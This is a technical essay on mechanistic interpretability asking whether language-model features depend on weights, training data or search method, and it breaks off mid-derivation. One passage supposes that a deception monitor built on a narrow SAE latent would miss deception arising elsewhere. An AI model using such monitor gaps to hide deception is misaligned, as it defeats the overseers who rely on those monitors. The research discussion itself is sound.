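# Do the features of a language model belong to its weights or to its training data?

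## What it means for a feature to depend on the weights or on the data

In research on the inner workings of neural networks, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a text being in French or a sentence being a question. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe interpretability, the field that studies features, as an attempt to find out what a model has learned and what causes its behaviour, whereas other methods look only at its output. Researchers have described thousands of features in language models, but they disagree about what those features depend on. On one view, a feature belongs to a particular network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. On another, it belongs to the training data, the text from which the model learned. On a third, it is a product of the method that researchers used to look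 for it.

Part of the disagreement is about what "feature" means. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things called features: a single unit of the network, a direction in the space of its internal values, and a node in a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour). In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by some thirty researchers, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the term still has no satisfying formal definition. The rest of the disagreement is about facts, and stating it requires some knowledge of how a language model computes.

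### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Most language models are transformers, which start by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in a table called the embedding. This vector is the starting value of what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and writes to. A layer reads by multiplying the stream by a matrix of weights, and writes by multiplying its result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream. The stream has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

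The model alternates between attention layers and feed-forward layers. Attention layers use several parallel units, called heads, to move information from the stream at one token to the stream at another. Feed-forward layers process each token's stream separately, using units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. After the last layer, a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The model's activations are the values of the stream and the neurons on a given text. They change with every token, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

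A training run starts from random weights and goes through the text in a random order. A single number, the seed, fixes these random choices, so two runs with the same data and different seeds end with different weights.

### Directions and sparse autoencoders

Most work on features assumes that a network represents a feature as a direction, a vector in its activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out this assumption. Under this assumption, a text that has one feature to degree 2 and another to degree 1 produces an activation near 2d₁ + 1d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the two directions. In the best-known example, from word embeddings, the vector for "king", minus that for "man", plus that for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". The activations are linear in the features, but a feature can be a very complicated function of the text.

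A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but a network can store more features than that if it tolerates some overlap, which is called superposition. Two directions at an angle of 80 degrees have a dot product of about 0.17, so when one feature is active, the other appears to be active at about 17 per cent of that strength. This error does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because the two then seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition by training a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were dense, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles, but when they were sparse, it stored additional ones as overlapping directions.

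Superposition makes the directions hard to find, because no single neuron or coordinate corresponds to them. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the finished model. In the version of Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, it works in two steps. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of numbers f(x), most of them zero:

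f(x) = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

A decoder then rebuilds the activation from that list:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Here E is the encoder's weight matrix, b and c are constant vectors that the SAE learns, and each dᵢ is a vector of length 1, a column of the decoder matrix. One entry of this dictionary, with its direction dᵢ and its activation fᵢ(x) on each input, is a latent. (Many papers call it a feature; Sharkey and colleagues prefer "latent" because "feature" already carries too many meanings.) Training adjusts all these quantities to make the following loss small on average:

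‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x))

The left term penalises bad reconstruction, and the right term penalises activity, which pushes most of the fᵢ(x) to zero. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how strongly activity is penalised relative to bad reconstruction, and m, the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

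This loss does not measure what the model goes on to do with x. Bricken and colleagues point out that, because the SAE is trained without information about a direction's effect on the output, that effect can serve as an independent check. They also leave open whether models really are made of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", though they lean towards the view that features have some existence beyond individual models.

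### A vector and a function

For each index, the decoder formula pairs a vector with a number, which *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) calls the feature vector and the feature activation. The feature vector is the direction along which a layer encodes the feature, given as a list of coordinates inside one network. The feature activation is a function from texts to numbers that measures how strongly the feature is present in the input. The activation of a feature for French, for example, is high on French texts and zero on others, and anyone can list these values without mentioning coordinates.

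The difference matters because the vector can change completely while the function stays the same. Suppose a toy model has a residual stream with two entries. French text puts 2 into the first entry, and a question puts 1 into the second, so a French question gives the stream (2, 1). One neuron reads the stream with weights (1, −1), multiplies the vector (0, 2) by the resulting value, and adds the product to the stream. The model then computes its output, a single score, by reading the stream with weights (1, 1). We can rotate everything by about 53 degrees by replacing each vector (a, b), whether activations or weights, with (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b).

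| | Original model | Rotated model |
|---|---|---|
| Direction for "French" | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Direction for "question" | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Stream for a French question | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) |
| Weights with which the neuron reads | (1, −1) | (1.4, 0.2) |
| Neuron's value | 1 | 1 |
| Vector the neuron adds | (0, 2) | (−1.6, 1.2) |
| Stream afterwards | (2, 3) | (−1.2, 3.4) |
| Output weights | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 1.4) |
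| Output score | 5 | 5 |

The rotation changes every coordinate of the stream, but the neuron, the output and the feature keep the same values. The dot product of the stream with the "French" direction is 2 for a French question in the original model, and in the rotated model it is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 2.2, which is also 2. For an English question it is 0 in both models. Someone who used the old direction (1, 0) in the rotated model would get 0.4 for the French question and −0.8 for the English one, and would not find the feature even though the model still has it.

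In general, write a layer as F(x) = Bσ(Ax), where A reads, σ is the nonlinear step and B writes. Let R be an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or a reflection), so that multiplying by its transpose Rᵀ undoes it. If the stream becomes Rx, replace A by ARᵀ and B by RB. The layer now reads ARᵀRx, which equals Ax, and adds RF(x), the old contribution in the new coordinates. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the rotation cancels before the nonlinear step and returns after it, so σ receives the same input as before. We can't use an SAE to distinguish the two models either. Rotating its encoder, its decoder and the vector b to match leaves every fᵢ(x) unchanged, and the loss too, because rotation preserves lengths.

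### When the symmetry is exact

Normalisation, which rescales the stream before a layer reads it, is a complication in full-size transformers. The variant called RMSNorm divides the vector by a multiple of its length, and rotation doesn't change that length. For transformers with this kind of normalisation, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that rotating the embedding, the unembedding and every reading and writing matrix in between yields an equivalent network. They used the theorem to compress models, rotating them so that the least important dimensions could be cut off.

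Most real models allow fewer changes of coordinates. After dividing by the length, they multiply each coordinate by its own learned number, called a gain, and unequal gains distinguish the axes. The older variant, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of all the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, showed that an RMSNorm model with its gains left in place allows only reorderings of the coordinates combined with flips of their signs, provided the gains distinguish the coordinates. A LayerNorm model allows only reorderings and a flip of all signs together. When Sweeney applied permitted changes to seven models, no output score moved by more than about 0.0001. Flipping individual signs in GPT-2, a LayerNorm model, shifted its scores by as much as 105.8.

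These limits concern how engineers store the weights more than what the network computes. Ashkboos and colleagues show that the gains and the mean subtraction can be merged into the neighbouring matrices without changing the output. After that, every rotation again leaves the output exactly the same. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, randomly rotated all the matrices of a 200-million-parameter model whose normalisation they had simplified so that it treated every axis the same. The rotation changed the loss by less than a change of seed would.

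In trained models, a few coordinates of the stream take extreme values, which would be unlikely if features lay in random directions. The same researchers provisionally attribute this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales its adjustments separately for each weight. A later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, describes an experiment in which a network's parameters are rotated, trained, and rotated back. Plain gradient descent produces the same model it would have produced without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one. The finished function therefore has a rotational symmetry that training with Adam lacks. Even so, Adam treats all the coordinates alike, and nothing in the random starting weights determines in advance whether coordinate 17 or coordinate 203 will be the extreme one.

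Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change what the layer computes, but rotating them would, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. According to Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, the layer computes the same result if we replace the reading matrix W₁ with PW₁, its bias b₁ with Pb₁ and the writing matrix W₂ with W₂Pᵀ, where P is a permutation matrix. A layer with 512 neurons therefore has 512! (512 × 511 × 510 × ... × 1) equivalent arrangements. Attention heads can be reordered in the same way. More changes are possible inside a head, because the two matrices that score one token against another affect the result only through their product. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists any invertible change to one of these matrices, combined with the inverse change to the other, as a symmetry.

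The coordinates of a direction are therefore always specific to one set of weights. This is true even of a feature that all models share, so it can't be what the parties disagree about. To have any content, the claim that a feature is specific to the weights must be about what the weights compute, ignoring differences that relabelling can remove, because the two models in the table store different numbers yet can't be told apart from the outside. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) shows how much a change of coordinates can matter in practice. It compared nine models that differed only in their seed. In most layers, an SAE trained on one model reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant guess would, until a single rotation aligned the two.

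### Three questions in place of one

Once we set coordinates aside, we can split the question in the title into three, about retraining, use and the search.

The retraining question is whether a model trained again would have the same feature, meaning one with the same activations on the same texts, even if a different vector carries it. One test is to retrain on the same data with a different seed. If the feature disappears, it depended on accidents of the run. The other test is to keep the seed and change the training data, and if the feature disappears then, it depended on the text. A feature can disappear in both tests without contradiction, because the training data affect a finished model only through its weights. For the same reason, the fact that a feature is in the weights is no argument against the view that it comes from the data.

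Whether the model uses the feature is a separate question. A model feature is one that the model's later computation uses. A dataset feature is a regularity of the text that shows up in the activations whether or not anything uses it. Suppose, for example, that the toy model's output weights were (1, −1) instead of (1, 1). The neuron and the output would then respond only to the difference between the two entries of the incoming stream. The sum of the entries would still vary from text to text, and a researcher could read it off exactly, but adding the same amount to both entries would not change the output. Barez and colleagues recall that between 2016 and 2019 researchers compiled a rich catalogue of information present in model activations, and they warn against drawing conclusions from its presence without care. To find out whether the model uses a feature, one has to change the activation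 along the feature's direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

The search question is whether researchers would still have found the feature if they had searched differently. They might have chosen another λ, a larger dictionary, or a method other than the SAE, or run other text through the model. One other method finds a contrastive direction, the difference between a model's mean activations on two sets of prompts that differ in one concept, such as cheerful and gloomy sentences. Another splits the weights, rather than the activations, into parameter components, which sum to the whole network.

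That last possibility makes the phrase "the data" ambiguous, because a study of features involves two bodies of text. The training data shaped the model's weights. Researchers run the analysis data through the finished model to find or describe its features, which leaves the weights unchanged. The choice of analysis data can still affect which features they find, so a new feature can appear in the results without the model having gained it. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lack a good latent for the model's refusal of harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text have one.

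The text used to train a model often overlaps with the text used to train its SAE. McCann's nine models were trained on the Pile, a large public text collection, and the activations for the SAEs came from a version of the same collection. A latent for legal citations might therefore exist because the models learned about legal citations or because the SAE saw many of them, and we can't tell which from the latent alone. To separate these explanations, an experiment has to change one body of text and hold the other fixed.

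Most combinations of answers are possible. A feature can recur in every retrained model without any of them using it, if it reflects a regularity that the input carries into the activations of any network. A model may also rely on one of several workable solutions to a problem, while a model trained from another seed relies on a different one. And a model can depend heavily on a feature that a given SAE misses, as the refusal example suggests. Someone can therefore consistently hold that features recur because of the training data, that the model uses them, and that SAEs find them unreliably.

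Evidence for one answer can depend on the others. Suppose two models trained from different seeds yield matching latents. If both searches used the same SAE recipe and the same analysis data, the match may come from something the models have in common or from the way they were searched. Agreement between the models supports the view that features come from the training data only to the extent that we can rule out the search as the cause of the match.

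## The view that features belong to the weights

On this view, a feature is a working part of one trained network. Training text shaped the weights, but after training the weights alone determine how the model computes, so they should also determine which features it has. A latent that the network doesn't use is only a dataset feature, however clear it looks. The view is mainly about whether the network uses a feature, and it leaves open whether a retrained model would have the same features.

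### Recognising features without the dataset

Stefan Heimersheim (2024), in *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features…*, asked for features that are a property of the model's weights and that a researcher could recognise without the full dataset. Toy models have such features. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions. Its weight matrix has two rows and five columns, and each column is the direction of one feature. When the features are sparse, the columns often form a regular pentagon, which a researcher can see by plotting the matrix's ten entries.

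An SAE recovers the same directions in that case because it has the same task as the toy network, which is to compress sparse features. A language model's task is to predict text, so Heimersheim worries that the best way to compress its activations may differ from the way the model divides them up.

He imagines a language model trained on the Pile with Wikipedia removed, and an SAE trained on that model's activations over text that includes Wikipedia. He expects the SAE to find Wikipedia latents, perhaps one for citation syntax and another for the objective style. These would not be features of the model, because the model was not trained on such text and has no direction reserved for it. The SAE could still find them because similar inputs produce similar activations in almost any network, so the activations on Wikipedia pages would resemble one another. With real text the case would be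 less clear, because the model would have been trained on footnotes and encyclopaedic prose from other sources and might well use features for those.

Heimersheim objects to SAE latents that exist only because a concept is common in the analysis data. He argues that using the model's own training data for the analysis would not fix this, because a concept can be common in that text without the model using it. He does not mind if an SAE misses a feature because the concept is absent from the analysis data, since the model still has the feature.

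Heimersheim also proposes a challenge, which is to tell five real SAE latents from five invented ones with similar properties, using only the model and at most one prompt. One way to attempt this is to perturb the activations along each direction. The challenge is for people who say that a model understands the world through the features that SAEs reveal. Heimersheim grants that someone who wants SAEs only as a convenient way to describe and steer activations doesn't need to pass it.

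The difference could matter in practice. Suppose an SAE, trained on a model playing Risk and Civilization, finds a latent for strategic deception. The model may use a broader feature for power dynamics, and the deceptive moves in those two games may happen to cluster in one direction. A monitor built on the latent would then miss deception that the broader feature causes elsewhere.

### Structure in the activations that the model does not use

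Researchers who share this worry have illustrated it with small examples in which we know what the model computes.

Suppose a model with two inputs computes 3x + 2y, and y equals x² throughout the data. The activations then lie along a parabola, and an SAE will learn latents for different stretches of it. But no weight depends on the relation between x and y. The model applies the same rule to the point (1, 5), which is off the parabola, and outputs 13. Text contains far more regularities than a finite model can exploit, and many of the unused ones survive in the activations, because activations are only transformed inputs. Looking at two layers together does not remove these regularities, since a layer that only rotates the plane preserves the parabola.

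A dictionary can also divide up a real structure in the wrong places. Suppose the activations follow a curve through ten-dimensional space. An SAE with 500 latents may assign each latent a tiny segment, while the model's later layers read the same curve through 100 directions that are coarse along most of it and fine in a few crucial stretches. Some latents will resemble some of the model's directions, but most probably won't. SAEs trained on GPT-2 small's residual stream before its first layer find a set of latents arranged along a curve, which encodes each token's position in the text.

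A third example concerns features that combine. A model stores blue, red, square and circle as four directions of length 1, at right angles to one another, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. The activation for a blue square is the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions. We train an SAE with four latents on blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, leaving out its constant vectors for simplicity. Two dictionaries would do the job:

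| | Latents for colours and shapes | Latents for whole objects |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | blue, red, square, circle | (blue + square)/√2, and so on |
| Active on a blue square | two latents, each at strength 1 | one latent, at strength √2 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Activity penalty | 2λ | 1.41λ |

Latents for whole objects and latents for their parts both rebuild the activation exactly, but those for whole objects incur a smaller sparsity penalty, so the SAE learns "blue square" even though the model uses "blue" and "square". Changing the penalty's weight, λ, does not fix this. When more features are active at once, the penalty favors the parts instead. If three features from each of two families occur together, an SAE needs 3 × 3 = 9 active latents to cover the pairs but only 3 + 3 = 6 to cover the parts. It will then learn the parts, which may or may not be what the model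 uses, since the number of active latents is not necessarily related to what the later layers read.

The last example shows that a computation can leave by-products in the activations. Consider a layer of ten ReLU neurons that has to compute x² for x between 0 and 1. In one solution, neuron k, for k from 0 to 9, has the activation ReLU(x − k/10), and the output is the sum of the activations, weighted by 0.1 for neuron 0 and 0.2 for each of the others. At x = 0.5, the activations are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and five zeros, so the output is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.25. Between multiples of 0.1, the output is too high by at most 0.0025.

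Later layers receive only one direction of this ten-dimensional space, the one given by the output weights (0.1, 0.2, …, 0.2). Raising neuron 1 and lowering neuron 2 by half as much leaves the output unchanged, and there are nine independent changes of this kind. As x varies, the ten activations trace a path that bends at every multiple of 0.1. An SAE trained on them might learn a latent for "x is between 0.3 and 0.4", which is easy to label, but probably not one for x².

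Here the output weights show which direction the next layer uses. Finding such directions would be much harder in a layer of 40,000 neurons that computed 80,000 such functions, using ten neurons for each. The average neuron would take part in 20 functions, and the ten-dimensional regions would overlap. Many latents would seem to relate to some subtask without matching anything that the next layer uses. Gradients offer some help. In the ten-neuron layer, the gradient of the output with respect to the activations points along the output weights at every x, so it reveals the direction, which the activations alone do not show.

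Critics have replied that the shapes example proves less than it seems to. Every red thing in it is a square or a circle, so adding the effects of the red-square and red-circle latents gives the effect of red, and a researcher learns which concepts the model represents either way. Defenders answer that the same argument would apply to the raw neurons, since everything else can in principle be recovered from them too. If we need the later computation to reassemble the model's features, then that computation, rather than the SAE, identifies them. I find this answer persuasive about what counts as a model feature, but the SAE's version can still be useful to someone who only wants to know what information is present.

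### Splitting the weights into parts

If the weights contain the whole computation, one could try to split them up directly, without decomposing any activations first. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD treats all the network's weights as one long vector and looks for vectors of the same length, called parameter components, that sum to the original weights. Each component should be simple, and as few as possible should be necessary for any given input.

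Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue using neurons spread over several layers. Braun and colleagues argue that a single vector in weight space implements this fact. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output on texts that call for the fact, while deleting the vector from the weights leaves the output on other texts unchanged.

APD turns the three properties into three losses. The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the original weights θ and the sum of the components, P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C. For minimality, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on an input x. It then runs the network with only the k largest contributors and penalises any difference from the original output. The simplicity loss penalises the approximate rank of each component's matrices, which is the number of independent directions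 they read and write.

In the toy network with five features and two dimensions, a component should hold one column of the weight matrix and zeros everywhere else. The five components then add up to the matrix, and an input with one active feature needs only one of them. APD recovered such components up to a small error. It also worked on a toy network that computes more functions than it has neurons, and on one that spreads each function over several layers. In these cases the researchers knew the right answer beforehand.

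Every APD component has as many entries as the whole network, which makes the method too expensive for large models. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), the group's next method, splits each weight matrix separately into subcomponents of rank one:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ

Each subcomponent reads the incoming activation along the direction v and writes along the direction u. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows superposition. A second network, trained alongside the subcomponents, estimates a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent at each token. An importance of 0 means that removing the subcomponent at that token would not change the model's output.

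SPD tests these estimates by multiplying each subcomponent by a random number between its g and 1. The output should stay the same for any of these numbers. This test is stricter than removing all the unneeded subcomponents together. If one subcomponent raises a score by 3 and another lowers it by 3, deleting both leaves the score unchanged, but deleting only one shifts it by 3, so SPD has to count both as important.

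*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduces the latest version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It uses random multipliers and also searches, by gradient ascent, for the permitted multipliers that change the output most. Its loss has five terms. The first two penalise changes in the output under random and adversarial multipliers. The third penalises the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents and tokens, for some positive power p, which keeps the number of important subcomponents low. The fourth further penalises subcomponents that are important on many tokens, to break up those that serve several unrelated functions. The fifth keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original matrix, and a remainder term makes up any difference.

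### A language model in ten thousand pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile. They made 38,912 subcomponents available for the model's 24 attention and feed-forward matrices. The method used 9,972 of them, and an average of 205 at any one token. The next table gives the model's loss on held-out text when they ran it on the subcomponents without the remainder term. The right-hand column gives the share of the original training run that the model had needed to reach the same loss.

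| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones at random strength | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The right-hand column shows that the omitted parts matter, even though the losses look close together. In the harsher adversarial test, the output's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging multipliers and 40.2 after 320 steps. Setting every matrix to zero gives about 67. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts are therefore very important. The researchers expect to improve on this, but they think complete robustness would be too much to ask, since an adversary can also exploit random noise in unused circuitry.

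Bushnaq and colleagues studied a single prediction and found that a small set of subcomponents can produce it when run alone but still fail the strict test. On "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Six subcomponents raise the probability to 0.895 when they run alone. Four of them carry information about femaleness forward from "princess", and two respond to the verb. But when the researchers let the other subcomponents return in adversarial combinations, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set of 150 subcomponents held up much better, at 0.443.

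One result that directly supports this view is that VPD used about the same number of subcomponents whether it had half, twice or four times the original number available. The number of SAE features, by contrast, depends on the researcher's choice of dictionary size m, because an SAE with a larger dictionary tends to split broad latents into narrower ones. Transcoders, which are related to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, also kept using more latents as their dictionaries grew. VPD's stable count suggests that the network, rather than the researcher, may determine the number of parts it finds.

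The parts themselves are less stable. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition of the same model with different seeds and matched each vector to its nearest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles) was 0.48 for the write vectors and 0.52 for the read vectors, compared with about 0.13 before training. For whole subcomponents, which combine the two, it was 0.28. Transcoders trained layer by layer reached 0.81. Since the weights were the same in every run, these results are a difficulty for the view that the weights determine a unique set of parts, which Bushnaq and colleagues also doubt. They suggest that a network may have a whole space of equally faithful decompositions, and they consider faithfulness to the mechanism more important than agreement between runs.

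VPD has also had trouble with larger models. In May 2026 its developers announced that the approach was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" (LessWrong (Curated & Popular) podcast, 2026). Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, then tested it on single matrices from three pretrained models. They showed a judge model four passages on which a component was active and one intruder, so guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. With VPD, the judge found the intruder 37 per cent of the time in GPT-2 small, 20 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 22 per cent in Qwen-3-8B, compared with 68, 62 and 57 per cent with their own method.

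Cao and colleagues' explanation is that a matrix can be decomposed in many ways, and that the weights alone do not show which parts the model actually uses. Their method therefore pairs each weight component with a feature of the activations, so that the two turn on and off together. It also drops the requirements that the components sum to the weights and that the unneeded ones can be removed in any combination. The intruder test measures whether passages form a coherent group, and a dataset feature can produce such groups as well as a model feature can, so high scores on this test do not refute the weights view. Their editing test is a bigger problem for VPD. In Qwen-3-8B, deleting the components their method chose for a target feature affected that feature 6.7 times as selectively as deleting random components did. The figure for VPD was 0.9, no better than chance, although the targets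 in this test were themselves SAE latents.

### How data enters the definition

Parameter decomposition is meant to find a model's features in its weights, but it also depends on a dataset, because it measures how many components each input needs. Braun and colleagues define minimality over the network's training distribution. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, is the sum of two rank-one parts that read and write along (1, 0) and (0, 1). It is also the sum of two rank-one parts that read and write along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). If every input is a multiple of (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first decomposition needs one part per input and the second needs two. If the inputs lie along the tilted directions instead, the second needs one and the first needs two. Which decomposition is minimal therefore depends on the data, even though the matrix is the same.

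Inside a network, however, other weights restrict the inputs a matrix can receive. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the stream starts at one of 50,277 points, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the embedding table lists them all. The weights therefore contain some of what looks like information about the inputs. But the activations in later layers depend on which tokens follow one another, and the table does not contain that information.

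The rule about removing parts in any combination also limits how far the data can shape a decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues consider a sham decomposition with a separate component for every text in the dataset, each built to give the right output on its own text. Only one component is necessary per input, and the reconstruction is perfect, but the result is a lookup table that does not reflect the network's internal workings. It fails as soon as components for other texts are switched back on, because they interfere. The same rule should count against a Wikipedia component in Heimersheim's example. If the model handles Wikipedia pages with general machinery, switching a piece of that machinery on or off would disturb the computation on other texts. How firmly the rule excludes such pieces depends on how well a decomposition withstands the adversarial search, and the present one fails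 after a few dozen steps.

### Weights between things that never occur together

Even if we had the right features, we would face another difficulty, because the weights between features overlap when the features share dimensions. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31, while directions two places apart have a dot product of −0.81. If we read the network's weights from feature to feature, we would find that each feature excites two others and inhibits the remaining two. The network's task requires none of these connections, which result from fitting five directions into a plane.

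Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied such by-products, which they call interference weights, in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They trained toy networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions from two different seeds and compared the resulting connections. The useful connections were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a version with two groups of features that never occurred together, the weights between the groups varied more than those within them, and some were very large and negative. Errors in the weights between groups had little effect on the training loss, so training did little to correct them.

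The same paper questions parameter decomposition's assumption that a network's weights are a sum of parts with separate jobs. Suppose a network has to double two features and stores them as opposite directions along a single line. A single weight of 2 doubles both, whereas adding two separate doubling mechanisms would give a weight of 4. One can call this weight a single shared component, but Olah and colleagues think that description becomes less natural when features share their weights only partly.

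Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found the phenomenon in a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code. They multiplied out its matrices to see how much each token raises the score of every next token through the stream. For the token "IN", which occurs in the capitalised word ACETYLCHOLINE, the largest of these weights favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Someone with access only to the weights would conclude that "utions" is the token the model most strongly predicts after "IN", but the weight is an accident of compression that other paths usually outweigh.

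Turner and colleagues defined two quantities to find the connections that matter. The helpfulness of a weight is the average rise in the model's loss when they remove it. Its effectiveness measures how much it changes the output probabilities, whether or not the change improves the predictions. For a weight that adds an amount a to the score of one token, with current probability p, effectiveness is the average over texts of ½a²p(1 − p). With a = 2, the expression inside the average is 0.42 when p = 0.3 but about 0.0002 when p = 0.0001, so a large weight towards a token that is never plausible in context has almost no effect. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the token's most effective weights, and its helpfulness was negative.

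When the authors ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" fell and the correct "E" rose to second place. Across the whole model, they could delete the least effective 70 per cent of the expanded weights while raising the loss by only 0.01. The size of a weight was a much poorer guide, though not always a bad one. For instance, the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text led to pieces of Chinese characters, as one would expect. Both measures are averages over text, and neither can be computed from the weights alone. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between the parts that APD and VPD find.

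A defender of the weights view can reply that interference weights are still part of the network. Olah and colleagues accept that these weights describe real connections, and mention a hypothesis that they help cause adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. On a strange enough text, the push from "IN" towards "utions" might decide the output. The weights then determine what the model would do on any text, and we use the data to find which connections matter for ordinary text. But a feature is supposed to be one of the parts that ordinary computation relies on, so this reply does not restore Heimersheim's original demand. A weaker version remains, in which features depend on both the weights and the distribution of the training data. It still excludes latents that exist because of the analysis data.

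### What the inputs stand for

Another objection is that we cannot learn what a feature means from the weights alone. We may understand every weight in a classifier that separates A from B perfectly and still not know whether it is safe, because the same weights could be harmless or dangerous depending on what A and B are. Similarly, a language model's weights operate on token numbers, and a separate table matches each number to a piece of text, such as "princess". Without the table, we could still work out which numbers the model treats alike, but we could not call any feature "femaleness".

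This shows that naming a feature takes more than the weights, but not that the feature's existence depends on anything else. The missing information is also smaller than a dataset, since a vocabulary table is enough to read the weights from "IN" as statements about words, and Heimersheim's challenge also allows a prompt. For features deeper in the network, researchers rely on text. Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model up to 30 passages on which a subcomponent was important, along with statistics about the tokens involved, and asked for a label of about eight words. On closer inspection, they noticed that some labels missed part of what a subcomponent did. Different passages could produce a different label for the same weights.

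## The view that features come from the training data

On this view, the training data determine a network's features and the weights only store them. This goes further than the weaker version of the weights view, which says that the data partly determine the features. Two networks trained on the same text from different seeds would learn the same regularities and so have the same features, even if they used different coordinates. The view mainly answers the retraining question.

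### Properties that every large network would represent

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered several definitions of a feature. One counted only properties that people can understand, but this would exclude a chemical structure that AlphaFold, the protein-folding network, might discover before any chemist did. Their last proposal was that a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. A smaller network may have to store the property in superposition instead. Curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved edges in images, fit this definition because they appear in many vision networks.

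The definition does not refer to any particular set of weights. The networks it covers share only their data and their task, so a feature in this sense belongs to the data and the task. The definition does not settle whether a given network uses the feature or even has it. It is also hard to apply. Researchers can confirm a candidate by finding it in many networks, but failing to find it proves little, because a larger network might still have it.

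John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis offers a reason why large networks should learn similar features. Most details of a physical system have no effect on anything far away from it. For example, predicting how a tank of gas will affect its surroundings requires knowing its temperature and pressure but not the positions of its molecules. If much of the world can be summarized this compactly, very different learners, including people and neural networks, should arrive at roughly the same summaries.

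This hypothesis combines two claims, that different networks learn the same representation and that this representation matches something in the process behind the data. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, call the first statistical identifiability and the second structural identifiability. The second claim needs extra assumptions about the process, because networks could all learn the same representation without it matching anything in that process. A version of the first claim has been proved for language models.

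### Equal predictions, equal representations

The proof concerns the last step of a language model. Let f(x) be the vector that the model has computed for a text x just before the unembedding, and let g(y) be the unembedding's vector for token y. The model's probability for y is then

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of exp(f(x)·g(y)) over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that a second model, with f′ and g′, gives every token the same probability after every text. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed that f′ must then be a linear transformation of f.

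Pick a reference token y₀ and divide the probability of y by that of y₀. The sum Z(x) cancels, and taking logarithms gives

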